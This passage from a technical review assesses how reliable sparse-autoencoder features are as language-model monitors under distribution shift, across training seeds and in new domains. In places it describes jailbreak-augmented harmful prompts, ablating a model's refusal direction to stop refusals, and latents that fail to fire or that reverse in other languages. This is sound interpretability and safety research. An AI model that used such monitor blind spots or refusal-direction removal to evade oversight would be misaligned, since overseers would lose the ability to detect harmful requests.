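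The SAEs fit this account badly. Their subspaces were already close to the maximum distance on the text they were trained on, with an overlap of about a quarter, so a shift could not reduce the alignment much further. For the kind of dictionary this literature mostly uses, this casts doubt on one premise of the account, that a trained dictionary concentrates where its training activations do, though it doesn't mean the SAEs were poor.

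### Retraining the dictionary or rotating it

One remedy is to train the SAE on the new inputs, but this can make it worse on the old ones. When Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned their whole SAE on United Nations debates, the variance it explained on debates rose to 85%, but on general text it fell from 72% to 52%. Their own method, SAE Boost, freezes the SAE and trains a second, smaller one to reconstruct what the first one misses in the new domain. With 1,024 extra latents, about five of them active per token, the variance explained rose to 72% on chemistry and 73% on Russian, while performance on general text changed by less than 1%. Because the old latents fire exactly as before, this method seems much safer for anyone who relies on existing labels, although the new latents need labels too.

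*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains the SAE on text that the language model generates from only a start marker, so that the dictionary matches the model's own distribution rather than that of an outside corpus.

Lim and colleagues' Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) needs no further training. From about 2,000 unlabelled activations it estimates the new active subspace, and then changes the decoder in two steps:

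1. It rotates the dictionary's subspace onto the new active subspace. Of all the rotations that do this, it picks the one that keeps the dictionary closest to the original.
2. It refits the decoder directions by least squares to reconstruct the new activations. Penalties discourage moving away from the rotated dictionary or out of the new subspace.

The encoder stays fixed. In the two-dimensional example, ignoring thresholds and offsets, the latent's value is the horizontal part of the activation. With the old decoder direction, the mean squared error is 3. Rotating that direction by 30° reduces the error to 1.41, and refitting the decoder without a penalty reduces it to 1.29. The error can't reach 1 because the encoder still computes the latent's value along the old direction.

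To test the method, the team replaced activations with reconstructions and measured the model's score for a target word. They removed the top 32 latents and divided the resulting drop in score by the change from removing every latent. They treat a higher ratio as more faithful, since it suggests that the top latents drive the output. But the ratio often exceeds 1, meaning that removing 32 latents lowered the score by more than removing all of them changed it, so it isn't obvious that a ratio of 1.6 indicates greater faithfulness than a ratio of 1.0.

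For the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts, GAE raised this ratio from 0.74 to 0.96. It also reduced how much using reconstructions changed the model's loss, from 0.047 to 0.0014. SAE Boost, the best of the trained alternatives, reached a ratio of 0.92 and a loss change of 0.021. FaithfulSAE's ratio was 0.74, the same as with no adaptation. GAE took 0.5 seconds on GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds on Pythia, not counting the search for good settings, while the methods that trained on 100 million tokens took 39 minutes to four hours.

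GAE had the best result in most of the other comparisons, but some of the margins are tiny. On later web text with the Pythia SAE, its ratio was 1.677, compared with 1.681 for an SAE retrained from scratch. The main comparisons have no error bars and use one random seed. The team chose GAE's settings separately for each kind of text by monitoring the same ratio and loss on a held-out sample.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with a public SAE of 131,072 latents, the gains were small. The ratio rose from 0.789 to 0.794, a version of it averaged over several numbers of removed latents rose from 0.572 to 0.597, and the change in loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060. GAE still beat fine-tuning on all three measures and took about 30 seconds instead of more than five hours. This is probably evidence that the method takes little compute and does no harm at that scale, but not that misalignment was a large problem for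 that SAE.

### Does the gap explain the failures?

If the gap were what makes explanations unfaithful, closing it should make them faithful. Lim and colleagues ran each step of GAE separately on the GPT-2 transcoder with hallucination prompts:

| | Gap | Ablation ratio | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | not given |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
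| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

Rotation alone eliminated the gap but made the ablation ratio much worse. Refitting alone left most of the gap but produced about half the improvement in the ratio and most of the improvement in loss. Starting from a rotated dictionary seems to help the refit, but the size of the gap doesn't determine faithfulness by itself.

Rotation isn't always harmful. In four of the six SAE settings, the team selected a version of GAE that used rotation alone. But these versions used r = 512 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (two thirds) or 1,024 of Pythia's 2,048 (half), far more than the few dominant directions the theory describes.

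Faithfulness also deteriorates less than one would expect. Lim and colleagues report ablation ratios for unadapted dictionaries on held-out text from the training corpus, and in only one of nine comparisons is the ratio clearly lower on shifted inputs. It falls from 1.01 to 0.74 for the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts. For the Pythia transcoder, the ratio was 0.75 on held-out text and between 0.83 and 1.09 on shifted inputs. Ratios from different texts aren't strictly comparable, so these results are weak evidence that nothing went wrong, but they give little support to the claim that faithfulness generally falls.

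GAE improved the ratio even on held-out training text, from 1.01 to 1.11 for the GPT-2 transcoder and from 1.44 to 1.51 for the Pythia SAE. Lim and colleagues suggest that any sample of 2,000 activations has its own geometry to correct for. A simpler explanation is that refitting a decoder to a model's activations helps somewhat even without a distribution shift. Some of the gains under shift are too large for that effect alone to explain. For the Pythia transcoder on financial filings, the ratio rose from 0.83 to 1.65.

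I think the bounds describe projection loss well but predict causal effects poorly. Similarly, *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries trained on one astronomy model and found that their FVU did not indicate which would steer the model well, though all of them steered it better than a random direction did.

### The same latents with different effects

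Because GAE doesn't change the encoder, each input activates the same latents at the same strengths as before. Lim and colleagues note that the latents may not keep the same meaning, since a latent's effect depends on its decoder direction, which GAE changes.

The team checked this with latents chosen on training text for nationalities, first names and professions. On new prompts, a latent's direct contribution to the relevant words kept its sign in 93% to 96% of cases, and the average contribution rose slightly (from 1.31 to 1.39 for nationalities). In another example, three latents' contributions to nationality words changed from negative to positive, but this is weaker evidence because the team selected those latents by their effects after adaptation.

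The fixed encoder is a more serious limitation for a monitor. GAE may better explain what a latent contributes when it fires, but it can't make the latent fire on inputs the encoder misses, such as the nurse's shorthand in the dosage example.

### Directions that were wrong from the start

Shifts can also break a dictionary without introducing new directions. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations made from known concepts, but withheld certain combinations of concepts from training. For instance, concept 1 might appear only with concept 2 in training and only with concept 3 in testing. An SAE can then do well in training by partly tracking concept 2 when it should track concept 1.

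To find the source of the failures, the team replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions separately for each input. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes gave about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA did little better than the SAE's own encoder, so the learned directions were the main problem.

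Lim and colleagues describe a dictionary that fits its training inputs but stops fitting when the inputs change. In the explanation above, by contrast, the directions were already wrong, but the error didn't show on the training inputs. The merging and absorption described in the previous section would produce such errors, and rotating the dictionary towards the directions with the most energy isn't designed to correct them. The SAEs' poor alignment with their own training text is compatible with this explanation, but even correct directions need not lie mostly along those with the most energy.

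How much of this happens in language models remains uncertain. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could test real activations only on familiar kinds of text, because no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts. They also have no ready replacement for sparse autoencoders, since the classical method of learning a dictionary also failed to find the right directions with 5,000 concepts.

### When a sparse rule must transfer

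While these accounts describe ways to fail, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study when out-of-distribution generalization is guaranteed. They call a rule sparse if it depends on few features of the input. In an SAE, sparsity instead means that few latents are active at a time.

Suppose that a true rule f and a learned rule h each depend on at most k of n features, and that h agrees with f on m random training examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the error rates, m must be at least of the order of

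(d + k log n) / ε

where d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the allowed rules on k features are. Then, with high probability, h disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This holds on the training distribution and on every other distribution in which the features used by either rule have the same joint distribution. All the other features can change in any way at all.

The condition has to cover the features that h uses as well as those that f uses. Suppose the true rule f is "x₁ = 1" and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule h, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1", then fits the training data perfectly. If x₂ is always 1 in the new data, h is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁ has not changed.

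Matching the distributions is more demanding than searching through many features. Picking one latent out of n = 65,536 adds only a term proportional to ln n, which is about 11, so a large dictionary isn't in itself an obstacle.

A weaker version of the theorem requires only partial overlap. It assumes that any event with a probability of at least ε in the new data was at least r times as probable in training, where r is between 0 and 1 (and unrelated to the dimension r above). The number of examples needed then grows roughly as 1/r. In the earlier dosage example, the share of shorthand rose from 20% to 80%, so r is 0.25. An error rate of 20% in training can therefore become 20%/0.25 = 80% on the new texts, as it did for the absorbed latent. If shorthand had never appeared in training, r would be 0 and the theorem would give no guarantee.

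Aaronson and colleagues also trained models on census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then tested them on people in Texas. As the models used more columns of data, accuracy in California kept rising, to 88.1% on the training set. In Texas it peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. They present this only as an illustration, because they compared the columns one at a time and didn't know which ones the true rule used.

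Their theorem also has a version for rules that depend on a few directions in a space, which suits activations better. It requires the new inputs to have the same distribution as the training inputs within the subspace that the two rules use. For an SAE monitor, that subspace has to include every direction that affects whether the chosen latents fire and every direction that determines whether the concept is present. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a single latent depends on only one direction. With TopK, it also depends on all the latents that compete with it, so even a monitor that uses one latent may depend on more than the few directions the theorem allows.

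This condition can hold even when the faithfulness gap is large, because a shift could rotate most of the active subspace without affecting the directions that a particular monitor uses. It can also fail when the gap is small, because two sets of inputs could have identical second-moment matrices and still combine the relevant concepts differently.

Users can check part of the condition without labels by comparing the joint activations of their chosen latents on old and new texts. They can check the rest only if they already know which directions the network uses for the concept, and they usually trained the SAE to find those directions.

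## Retraining studies: whether the same features come back

To partly check whether latents follow directions the network uses, researchers can retrain the SAE from different random starting weights and see which latents come back. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the ideal case as one in which, given unlimited data, independent runs would arrive at approximately the same dictionary and the same latent activations, apart from the latents' order and sign.

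Real SAEs fall well short of this. How far short depends on the SAE's design and on what counts as a match.

### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 12 in another. Researchers usually pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. One method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a neighbour. Another uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

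Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.95 with B1 and 0.2 with B2, and A2 has 0.75 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. The nearest-neighbour rule matches both A1 and A2 to B1. The best one-to-one pairing is A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because its total similarity is 1.25, compared with 0.95 for the alternative. If a match needs a similarity of at least 0.7, the nearest-neighbour rule finds matches for both latents, but one-to-one pairing finds a match only for A1. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules and got nearly identical sets of matched latents.

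The usual threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46°. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions almost never come that close. But a similarity of 0.7 isn't a close match, because about half of one direction's squared length (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) is perpendicular to the other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best similarity, the share of latents with a best similarity above 0.7, and a stricter count that also requires the encoder directions to match.

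The share of features that count as the same can depend heavily on the similarity threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million activations with one trained on 500 million. For 67% of latents, matching by encoder and matching by decoder picked the same counterpart, but only 2.2% of latents also had similarities above 0.7. Comparisons between SAE designs seem more reliable than any single percentage. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, every design looked less stable, but the ranking of the designs didn't change.

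### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the strict count. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. They trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

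Many of the latents without a match had clear labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples because they were striking. Latents that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but a single SAE will still lack some interpretable latents that another run would have produced.

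They also found more overlap among ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this on GPT-2, using SAEs with 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
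| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU design is more stable than TopK but less sparse. It uses 91 active latents to reconstruct about as well as TopK does with 32. More training doesn't eliminate TopK's instability, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

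The team trained 96 SAEs in the main TopK setting, where a latent had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than 30% or 42%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the matching rule used only decoder directions and the dictionaries were smaller.

All of these figures may overstate agreement between runs, because both teams gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and note that a shared order probably makes latents easier to match. Two groups that each sampled their own training text would probably find less agreement.

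### What the unstable latents do

Losing a latent on retraining matters less if the latent contributed little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from the reconstructions in one test and unstable latents in another. They removed four times as many unstable latents because those fire less than half as often. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the variance explained and only modestly worsened next-token predictions. Removing the stable ones did much more damage.

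Stable and unstable latents also tend to have different labels. Among latents with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fired on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one on phrases like "as described above". GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone 88% of the time.

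These averages over ordinary web text are fairly reassuring for someone who wants a general picture of a network. They are less so for someone building a monitor, because a latent for a rare and dangerous request would contribute almost nothing to average reconstruction whether or not it was stable.

### Different latents in the same subspace

When a latent fails to reappear, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or described it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The effective rank of unstable latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions their directions spread over, was 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents in other runs well.

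Some of that overlap is unavoidable, since two random subspaces that each span 60% of a space's dimensions already overlap substantially. Better evidence comes from a classifier that identified unstable latents from their decoder directions. It was trained on one run and did almost as well on others.

To show how this could arise, the team built artificial activations in 32 dimensions, each the sum of eight features drawn from a known set of 100. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The same point in a plane can be reached by combining different directions. For example, (1, 1) is one step right plus one step up, or 1.41 steps along a diagonal. An SAE can therefore have low reconstruction error without recovering the directions that generated the data. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly,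 but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25.

Choosing different directions within the plane can't fully explain a figure that low. If a run placed just five latents at random angles in the plane, a given direction would have a match above 0.7 about 77% of the time. The learned latents probably also included directions from outside the plane, or very few of them covered the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say only that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, not that it explains all of them in real networks.

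If the explanation is right for many latents, a detector that uses a group of them might still work after retraining, even though no single latent reappears. Another option is to combine runs. The team pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It scored slightly better on label accuracy and on detecting concepts, and slightly worse on two tests that ablate latents.

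### Crowded latents are more stable

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run, using SAEs for small Pythia models. Their best predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, predictions based on crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often a latent fires and 87% for six statistics together.

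Crowded latents came back more often than isolated ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected isolated latents to be more stable because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different directions, as in the plane above.

Matched latents are probably the same latent and not just a nearby one, even in crowded regions, where a latent has more chances to land near something in the other dictionary. When the team rotated the other dictionary at random, no pair reached 0.7. Activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation near zero. The agreement was highest in the most crowded regions.

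I don't think this contradicts the findings about subspaces. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, about 8,600 stable latents are spread over roughly 600 dimensions, and about 1,600 unstable ones are spread over fewer than 500. The stable latents are therefore more tightly packed, even though they cover more dimensions.

A predictor trained on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on Pythia-410m as one trained on Pythia-410m's own results. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the team rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range, a step that doesn't require knowing which latents are stable. After that it ranked pairs correctly 77% of the time.

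### Matched latents with different effects

Two latents that point the same way and fire together might still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this directly on two image models by ablating one latent and, separately, its match from another seed, then comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

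Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Every pair that passed had both encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7. Of the pairs that met this condition, 59% passed in one setting, 79% in another and 89% in the third.

A test that needs less compute compares what the two latents add to the activations at their own layer. It correctly predicted the result of the full ablation for about 99% of pairs, so researchers could use it to screen matches before running the ablation. It is unknown whether the numbers would be similar for language models.

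### High scores without reproducible features

Most papers judge an SAE by its reconstruction, the accuracy of its labels, and how well its latents detect or edit concepts. These scores can be good long before the latents are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. At 25 million, reconstruction and the accuracy of single-latent detectors were already close to those of the 500-million SAEs. Several other scores rose and fell without a clear trend. Across the three training sizes, the share of latents that met the strict matching rule rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK SAEs, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for ReLU SAEs.

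Their main comparison lacks a second 500-million reference from another seed, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap is due to less data. The SAEs also appear to have had the same starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs they print as examples, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Some of the counterparts that agree without being similar may therefore just be latents that still resemble their shared starting point.

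Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE performs when some of its weights stay at or near their random starting values. They trained some SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with frozen random decoder directions and others with frozen random encoder directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, decoder directions could move only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. By the usual 0.7 threshold, every latent in this version still counts as the same feature as the random vector it started from.

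| | Soft-frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label accuracy | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen SAEs are only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to move by up to 37°, which gives training a lot of room in a space with thousands of dimensions. SAEs with completely fixed parts did clearly worse on some measures. They explained about 0.6 of the variance, and with a fixed encoder only about 30% of latents had a label accuracy above 0.7. So training does improve an SAE, but a label accuracy of 0.87 isn't good evidence that its latents are the network's own features.

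Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Checking stability can reveal some failures that these scores don't detect. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The latents could get accurate labels even though the model had learned nothing, but hardly any were stable across seeds.

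Stability doesn't prove that a latent is correct. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK on GPT-2, yet it recovered far fewer of the true features in the synthetic test. The two experiments used different data, so this comparison is only suggestive. A training objective that rewards absorption may also lead every seed to learn the same faulty latent.

### Changing the training data

Finding features that SAEs miss whatever their random seed requires changing the training text, as researchers did in 2024. They trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers tested whether the SAEs could reconstruct the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes the model much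 less likely to refuse.

The web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance on chat data and the chat SAE explained 81%, a seemingly small difference. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction. More than 32 latents from the web-text SAE were needed to approximate that direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The web-text SAE's most relevant latents responded to things like formatting tokens and line breaks in chemistry texts. Removing the direction of the best refusal latent also stopped more refusals when the latent came from the chat SAE.

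The researchers then repeated the training on the base model, the version before chat training. An SAE trained on chats with the base model reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model. The training text therefore mattered more than the model version, although chat training can also change refusal features. This is probably because harmful instructions are rare on the web, so giving them a latent would do little to improve a dictionary of this size. In synthetic tests, *Position* (2025) similarly found that the features an SAE learns reproducibly depend on how many latents it has available for each cluster of related features.

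The experiment used one small model and trained one SAE for each combination of text and model version. Since SAEs vary so much between seeds, another web-text run might have produced a better refusal latent. Seed variation is less of a concern for the whole-reconstruction result, which doesn't depend on finding one good latent. None of the studies described here ran the cleaner experiment, which would train SAEs with several seeds on each kind of text, then compare how well features match between texts with how well they match between seeds on the same text.

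Later work shows that the choice of data matters even within one corpus. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. The varied samples gave more accurate labels in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. They also contained unusually large activations, 29% larger on average in the smallest sample, so choosing for variety itself created a distribution shift. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *FaithfulSAE*'s finding that training on text the language model wrote makes SAEs more consistent across seeds.

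In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) instead keeps the dictionary fixed and changes the test text. He derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must meet. One is that no latent fires only when some other latent is active. In the earlier parent-and-child example, a child latent that fired only alongside its parent's latent would break this rule, and absorption would remove the violation. Real SAEs meet the conditions on their own training data but increasingly fail them as the test data gets further from it. A strange pattern of latents on unfamiliar text may therefore come from a dictionary that no longer suits the data, even if the language model is doing nothing unusual.

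## Transfer tests: SAE features as detectors in new domains

Transfer tests measure whether a latent still detects its concept in unfamiliar text, which we can't infer from a low reconstruction error or a match across seeds. Researchers choose latents, or train a probe on them, using labelled examples from one source, then test on labelled examples from another. Most also train a probe on the raw activations and test it on the same examples. This is called a dense probe because it can use every entry of the activation, whereas a sparse probe uses only a few latents.

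SAE features need to be compared with a dense probe because some new domains are hard for any detector. Several of the researchers expected the dense probe to do worse because, with thousands of weights, it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A detector that used only a handful of meaningful latents seemed less likely to do that.

The usual score is the AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a detector gives a higher reading to a random positive example than to a random negative one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on the detection threshold. Suppose a latent's activation is 8 to 10 on harmful training texts and 1 to 3 on harmless ones, so a threshold of 5 separates them. In a new domain, its activation is 3 to 4 on harmful texts and 0 to 1 on harmless ones. The AUROC is 1 in both domains, but with the same threshold the detector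 misses every harmful text in the new one.

### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tried to use activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model complied.

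The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply) to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some harmful requests into innocent tasks, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The 3,850 OOD examples came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that did not appear in training.

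The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training distribution and 0.999 on the OOD set. The best single latent could not separate the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents separated them and was nearly perfect on held-out prompts of the same kind. However, it did distinctly worse on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

One possible cause of the gap to the dense probe was the SAEs' training data. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, and on none of the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half of the gap. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference.

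The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but on the OOD set the drop was 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. So the reconstructions lost information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered more on the OOD set, and a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed almost all of the drop.

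The latents did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of those that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. They acknowledge that this slightly favours the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false clues. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that ordinary probes can also reveal such flaws if researchers check which tokens in a large corpus activate them most.

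### Answerable questions

Dense probes are not always so reliable. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied answerability, meaning whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They searched for latents with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of short passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. They then tested the latents on four other datasets:

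- IDK has passages and questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ has passages with yes-or-no questions.
- The equations dataset defines some variables and asks for a calculation, which may include an undefined one.
- The celebrity dataset asks the age of a person who is either a well-known actor or has an invented name.

The team used the largest Gemma Scope SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, with 131,000 latents, at layers 20 and 31. In most tests, they used a latent's score before the firing threshold was applied. This score can carry information even when the latent is off.

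At layer 31, the best latents were right about 80% of the time on new SQuAD questions, and the dense probe was right about 90% of the time. Both transferred inconsistently to other datasets. Several latents and the dense probe did well on equations, and a few latents matched the dense probe on IDK. A few also did well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ. Most results were worse at layer 20. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere.

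The dense probe's accuracy on the other datasets also varied a lot with which SQuAD examples the team sampled for training, although the resulting probes pointed in similar directions. Small differences between the probes that tests on SQuAD could not detect evidently affected their accuracy in the other domains.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found latents with over 80% accuracy on every one. At layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those selected using SQuAD. The team concludes that the standard search fails even when good latents exist.

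That conclusion may overrate the dictionary. With 131,000 latents to choose from and labels from the target dataset, a search can find a latent that separates the two classes for an incidental reason. For example, BoolQ's unanswerable questions were made by pairing a passage with a question from a similar example, so a latent could do well by detecting a mismatch in topic. The transfer tests may also understate how well latents transfer. They measured accuracy using the scale and offset fitted on SQuAD, so a latent that ranked BoolQ questions correctly but had lower activations would have scored poorly.

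The team also acknowledges that their method of training SAE probes was simple and that they could test only Gemma 2, because they found no usable answerability latents in the Llama 3 SAEs they tried.

### Translations and changed names

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested a wider range of concepts on Gemma 2 9B, also at layer 20, using an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 114 of which fire on a token. The study trained probes on eight tasks and tested each on 300 shifted examples. It changed the language for three tasks, and for three about historical figures it altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. For the other two, on grammar and logical entailment, it used existing versions that were deliberately difficult. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally transferred better than the SAE probe, sometimes by a wide margin.

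The researchers then tested whether the SAE probes were relying on false clues in three tasks with poor transfer. They had one language model describe the top eight latents for each task and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted examples by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. For the third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents. The original drops in AUC were much larger than these gains, so false clues were probably not the main problem.

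For detecting the phrase "living room", they found a more direct cause in the latent mentioned earlier, which fires in English but not in French. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded more strongly to the English than to any translation. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was based on English text and was correct for that text.

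A latent that stops activating in French is easier to cope with than one that starts to indicate the opposite. A small experiment posted on an online forum may have found an example of the latter. The author had GPT-4o mini translate 200 requests from a jailbreak benchmark into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, ran Gemma 2 2B's chat version on each version of the requests, and tested whether each latent in a 16,000-latent SAE predicted refusal. One latent predicted refusal in English (with a standardised coefficient of +0.98) and compliance in Japanese (−0.79). Dozens of other latents that predicted refusal in English lost that relationship in other languages, and some reversed it.

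This is weak evidence that the latents changed meaning. No person checked the translations. GPT-4o mini judged refusal from the first 30 tokens of each response, which may be too few if refusals in Japanese open with polite remarks. With thousands of latents to test, many would predict refusal in English by chance, and we should expect those to fail elsewhere. The reversal in Japanese was statistically strong on its own, but it was one example from a large search.

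Even a genuine reversal could come from differences in the model's behaviour across languages. The experiment compared latents with what the model did, and the model refused requests without a jailbreak less often in the other languages. A latent could respond to the same kind of request in English and Japanese while the model refused it only in English.

### Where SAE probes did better

The best evidence for SAE probes under a shift comes from detecting personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes an effort to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a shopping and services company. Goodfire, an interpretability company, was working with a customer, so it had a commercial interest in a good result.

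Goodfire could not train its probes on real customers' data, so it trained them on messages written by a language model and tested them on real messages, in English and Japanese. Goodfire used activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with 32,768 latents. The SAE probes detected more of the personal data than the dense probes, and their accuracy fell less from synthetic to real messages.

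Weak baselines have inflated the advantage of SAE probes before. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAE probes that combined information from a whole text beat ordinary dense probes, which used only the last token, on 19.6% of datasets. That fell to 8.7% when the dense probes could also combine tokens. Goodfire did include dense probes that combine tokens, called attention probes, and tuned them extensively. They came closer to the SAE probes but still did worse on real messages.

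A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat them on a looser measure. Goodfire also reports an F1 score of 96% for the SAE probe, compared with 51% for prompting Llama 3.1 8B directly. This shows that reading activations worked better than prompting this model, but not that SAE probes are better than dense probes, which also read activations.

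Goodfire offers several possible reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies. The shift may have been larger, the task was to classify single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On English text alone, the SAE probes had no advantage even on familiar data. The SAE was also smaller, with eight latents per activation dimension compared with 32 in most earlier work. Goodfire expects larger dictionaries to split concepts more finely and transfer worse when the probe has few training examples, which fits the theory of splitting.

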